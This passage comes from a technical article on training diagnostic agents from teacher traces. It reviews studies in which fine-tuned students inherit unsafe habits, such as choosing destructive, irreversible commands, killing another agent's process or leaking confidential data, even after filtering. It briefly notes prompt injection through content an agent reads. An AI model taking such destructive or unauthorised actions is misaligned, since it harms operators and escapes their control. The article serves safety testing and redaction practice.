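Other studies found similar losses in safety after different kinds of harmless training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a loss after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, though smaller than the loss from harmful examples. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports a loss in search agents after reinforcement learning, and adding a penalty during training restored the original level of safety.

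The amount of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, and found that they learned the coding task before they became harmful. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the harmful behaviour and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Insecure code is much more harmful training data than diagnostic traces, but a team that already saves several versions of its student during training can test each one for refusals as well as accuracy.

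*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) offers evidence that later training does not always erode safety. Plaut trained four open-weight models on safety and then on helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain remained after the second stage. Most of the tasks were legitimate requests with a hidden risk, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Plaut used preference optimisation, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning on traces.

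Plaut also found that all 19 open-weight models in the study typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, so they had little caution to lose. A team should therefore measure the untuned model as well as the student. In operations, a harmful instruction could come from a user or from the telemetry, because logs often record text that outsiders typed. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that instructions hidden in the content an agent reads can redirect it. A test set should include harmful instructions from both sources and count completed, refused and failed requests separately, since a student that fails at a harmful task now may manage it after more training.

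### Inherited traits

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text that doesn't mention them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that name. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

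*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. It depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, disappeared with full fine-tuning and never appeared in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student had a baseline preference for wolves of 8.9%. After training at rank 32, it named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from training, but only 12.9% without one.

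A diagnostic agent may be more exposed than that fragility suggests. Teams often use LoRA, and the effect was usually strongest when the system prompt was the same as in training, as it should be for an agent in production. However, a preference for wolves passed on through lists of numbers is very different from a habit of running commands.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested such a habit:

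1. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to prefer deleting things, using 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports.
3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "purge".
4. They trained a student, also Llama 3.1 8B, on the remaining plans.
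5. The student handled 100 ambiguous tasks, such as "Dealing with a suspicious file", with both destructive and reversible tools available.

They also trained two control students, one from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The table gives percentages. In the last two columns, the agent could investigate before it acted, and its commands took effect in a simulated system.

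| Model | Destructive first choice, single plan | Destructive first choice, with investigation | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Control, reversible tools | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

Part of the effect in the first column comes from the format of the training plans, which were short and immediately committed to one action. That part mostly disappeared when the agents could investigate first, but the deleting teacher's student still destroyed something in a third of its runs.

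Some of the effect carried over to a different model family. A Qwen2.5 7B student trained on the Llama teacher's plans chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, against 16.2% for untuned Qwen. Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. The three Llama students in the first column scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and one of the three Qwen students scored well below the untuned model.

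A second model read the filtered plans and removed one of 1,200, but the students trained on the rest were no safer. The student's scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics were close to the untuned model's, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Explicitly forbidding destruction in the prompt helped. Students then destroyed something in 0–3% of trials in every setting except one, where the rate was 14.1%.

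Longer traces gave a similar result in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026). Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 traces, some of which included harmful steps, such as killing another agent's process or lowering its priority. Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of a test scenario after fine-tuning on these traces, up from 4.6% before fine-tuning. When Dixit removed the harmful steps and trained on the rest, the rate was 24.6%. Fine-tuning on traces that were harmless from the start gave a rate of 15.5% when Gemini wrote them and 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Fine-tuning on ToolACE, a public set of tool calls, gave 7.3%.

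All of these rates come from a single test prompt, and ordinary loss of caution may explain part of the rise after harmless traces. Both studies show that cutting an unsafe command out of a trace may not be enough. However, they used deliberately created unsafe traces, so they don't show that an ordinary commercial teacher passes on dangerous habits through diagnostic traces. Leaving out the whole trace and collecting a new one from a teacher that behaves well is safer, but the student's behaviour still needs testing.

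Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student on ambiguous tasks. For a diagnostic agent, one such task could be a full disk that the agent can fix by deleting old files or moving them elsewhere. The test would measure how often the agent's first real action is irreversible. Because training runs differ so much, a team should test the exact version it plans to use, not an earlier run with the same data.

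### Secrets in the traces

Logs and configuration files can contain passwords, access keys and customer data, which end up in the trace when an agent reads them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) examined 6,708 public agent traces and found 62 distinct API keys (codes that give a program access to a service) in the written reasoning from real users' sessions. In one case, an agent repeated working credentials in its reasoning while cleaning up a code repository. Redaction therefore has to cover reasoning and tool calls as well as tool outputs.

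Loss masking does not replace redaction, because the masked text is still part of the student's input during training. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital reports in which patients' names appeared only in the input. They then prompted each model with the text just before a name, followed by the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before training and 91 after, but both totals included only 15 different names. Qwen3 1.7B went from 15 correct completions to 47, and from 12 different names to 19. Larger models gave mixed results, and Llama 3.1 8B completed fewer names after training than before.

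A secret is most dangerous when it has been removed from the input but remains in the text the student learns to write. Suppose a tool output shows a database password and the teacher uses it in its next command. If a redaction program hides the password in the output but not in the command, the student can no longer copy it and can predict the command only by memorising the password.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, measured this at OpenAI with canaries, which are fake secrets planted in training data. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to classify bank customers' questions. Some examples also contained an invented customer name and a four-digit code that the model had to repeat. After training, they hid the code, ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave them, and calculated

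exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, and a code in first place has the maximum, 13.3. When the code was visible in the training input, the median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When the code was hidden, the median reached the maximum within 16 appearances. The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy the code from the input, and when the researchers put a different code there, the models always repeated the new one.

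Redaction should replace each secret with its own placeholder, such as *PASSWORD_1*, everywhere it appears in a trace. Some incidents happen because a program uses the wrong password, and a student can learn to find this only if the trace still shows two different values. If the fault is a malformed password, the placeholder should also describe the defect.

The benchmark *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) used an automatic filter to remove file paths and possible personal identifiers from agent traces, followed by a manual inspection of every trace. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials and a secure store that releases them only when needed, so that fewer secrets reach the traces. If a team finds a credential in its traces, it should replace the credential itself as well as remove it from the text. Replacement makes any memorised copy useless,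 but it isn't possible for a customer's name or address.

### A test with planted strings

A team can use canaries to check both its redaction and its training:

1. Invent secrets in the same format as real ones and add them to copies of some training traces. Use different numbers of repetitions and spread them through the training run.
2. Run the redaction program and search the result for the planted strings. Any that remain reveal a gap in the redaction.
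3. In a separate experiment, train a student on traces with some canaries left in, using the same settings as for the real student.
4. Give the student the text around each canary with the secret hidden, with it visible and with a different secret in its place.
5. Compare the planted strings with similar ones that were never in the training data.

Only the test with the hidden secret measures memorisation. A student that repeats a visible secret may simply be copying it.

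Exposure measured in one experiment doesn't apply to another. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' bank test, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 when they came early in training and 13.3 when they came late. A learning rate that fell during training reversed this pattern. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all canaries were that rare and 13.3 when the data also contained more frequent ones. Recovering a canary is clear evidence of a problem, but failing to recover one shows only that the model didn't leak it under that test's conditions.

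The type of fine-tuning may also affect how much a model memorises, though the evidence conflicts. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA memorised far less than full fine-tuning in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that LoRA didn't prevent a model from memorising names paired with identity numbers. That model was trained for 20 epochs, far more than most student models trained on diagnostic traces, which may explain the difference.

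### Separating diagnosis from repair

Permissions limit the damage from an unsafe student, whatever it has learned. AOI divides the work among four agents:

| Agent | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Plans the investigation and chooses the next action | Reads shortened evidence and runs no commands |
| Probe | Lists components, reads logs and makes similar checks | Runs read-only commands |
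| Executor | Makes repairs | Runs commands that match one of 47 permitted patterns |
| Compressor | Shortens the outputs for the Observer | Reads the raw outputs and runs no commands |

In each round, the Observer chooses to investigate, repair or submit an answer, and writes an instruction for the Probe or the Executor. That agent runs the commands and saves the raw output. The Compressor reduces this output to at most 4,096 tokens, which the Observer reads in the next round. Before a repair, the Executor can ask the Probe for one more check. The system logs all the Executor's actions.

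The list of permitted patterns is the strongest protection in this design. AOI's developers trained the Observer, which decides when to call the Executor, and if training made it less cautious, it might request a repair too early. The list also can't ensure that a permitted command suits the incident. Restarting a Pod, for example, may be right in one case but destroy useful evidence in another, so a person should approve repairs. A team that only needs diagnoses can leave out the Executor.

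Read-only access can still leak secrets, because reading a stored password copies it into the trace. Kubernetes administrators can let an account read logs and Pods but not stored secrets, and the Probe's account should have this limit. It should be set in the account's permissions instead of the prompt, because a student may not follow the prompt.

AOI's developers argue that the separation also improves the agents' performance. GPT-4o-mini solved 58.1% of the benchmark's tasks in AOI and 43.0% in Stratus, an earlier system that combines reasoning and execution more closely. But AOI also manages memory and long outputs differently, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the permissions contributed.

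### Scoring forbidden actions

Even an agent with read-only tools can recommend a harmful repair, and an engineer might follow the advice. Edge Delta's benchmark checks for this by scanning the final answer for forbidden actions. The full score gives 0.5 for the cause, 0.3 for the repair and 0.2 for recommending nothing forbidden. Edge Delta's main results leave out the repair and divide by the remaining 0.7, which gives four possible scores:

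| Diagnosis | Nothing forbidden | Something forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The pass mark is 0.7, so a correct diagnosis with a forbidden recommendation would still pass. No model seems to have made such a recommendation, since every score on the 30 company incidents is either 1.00 or 0.29, and the averages on the 20 generic scenarios are consistent with the same two values. The test therefore found no difference in safety between the fine-tuned model and the untuned one. Even with no violations in 50 incidents, a model's true violation rate could be as high as about 6%.

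Counting forbidden actions separately would be more useful than including them in a combined score. Plaut's study scored safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3, and found that models that gained on one tended to lose on the other, which a combined score would have hidden. For a diagnostic agent, a team could count forbidden recommendations, forbidden commands that the permissions blocked, and forbidden commands that ran. Blocked commands matter because they show what the student would have done with wider access. The student should fail the incident if it takes any forbidden action, however good its diagnosis.

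### What a human reviewer should check

The student's explanation of a diagnosis is weak evidence of why the student chose that cause. Fine-tuning trains the student to write text like the teacher's, and the loss doesn't measure whether that text describes how the student reached its answer. Even a sound explanation can have little influence on the answer. In Lee and colleagues' traces, the chosen cause often contradicted the model's own analysis.

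The tool calls and their outputs are better evidence, because the harness records them and the student can't alter them. For example, if a student reports the selector mismatch in the currency Service, the reviewer should look for the call that returned the Pods' labels. This check applies evidence closure by hand to one incident.

A reviewer can work through these questions:

- Does each fact in the diagnosis appear in a tool output, and does it concern the component that the student names?
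- Which other causes would fit the same outputs, and did the student run a check that rules them out?
- Did the student try any command outside its task, including commands that the permissions blocked?
- Does the proposed repair address the confirmed cause, and can someone reverse it?

In AOI, the Observer reads only the Compressor's shortened version of the raw outputs, so a wrong diagnosis may come from a log line that the Compressor dropped. The reviewer needs to compare the two versions to see which agent made the mistake and needs correction. Passwords and customer data are also most likely to remain in the raw outputs, so a team should restrict who can read them and redact any copy it keeps for training.
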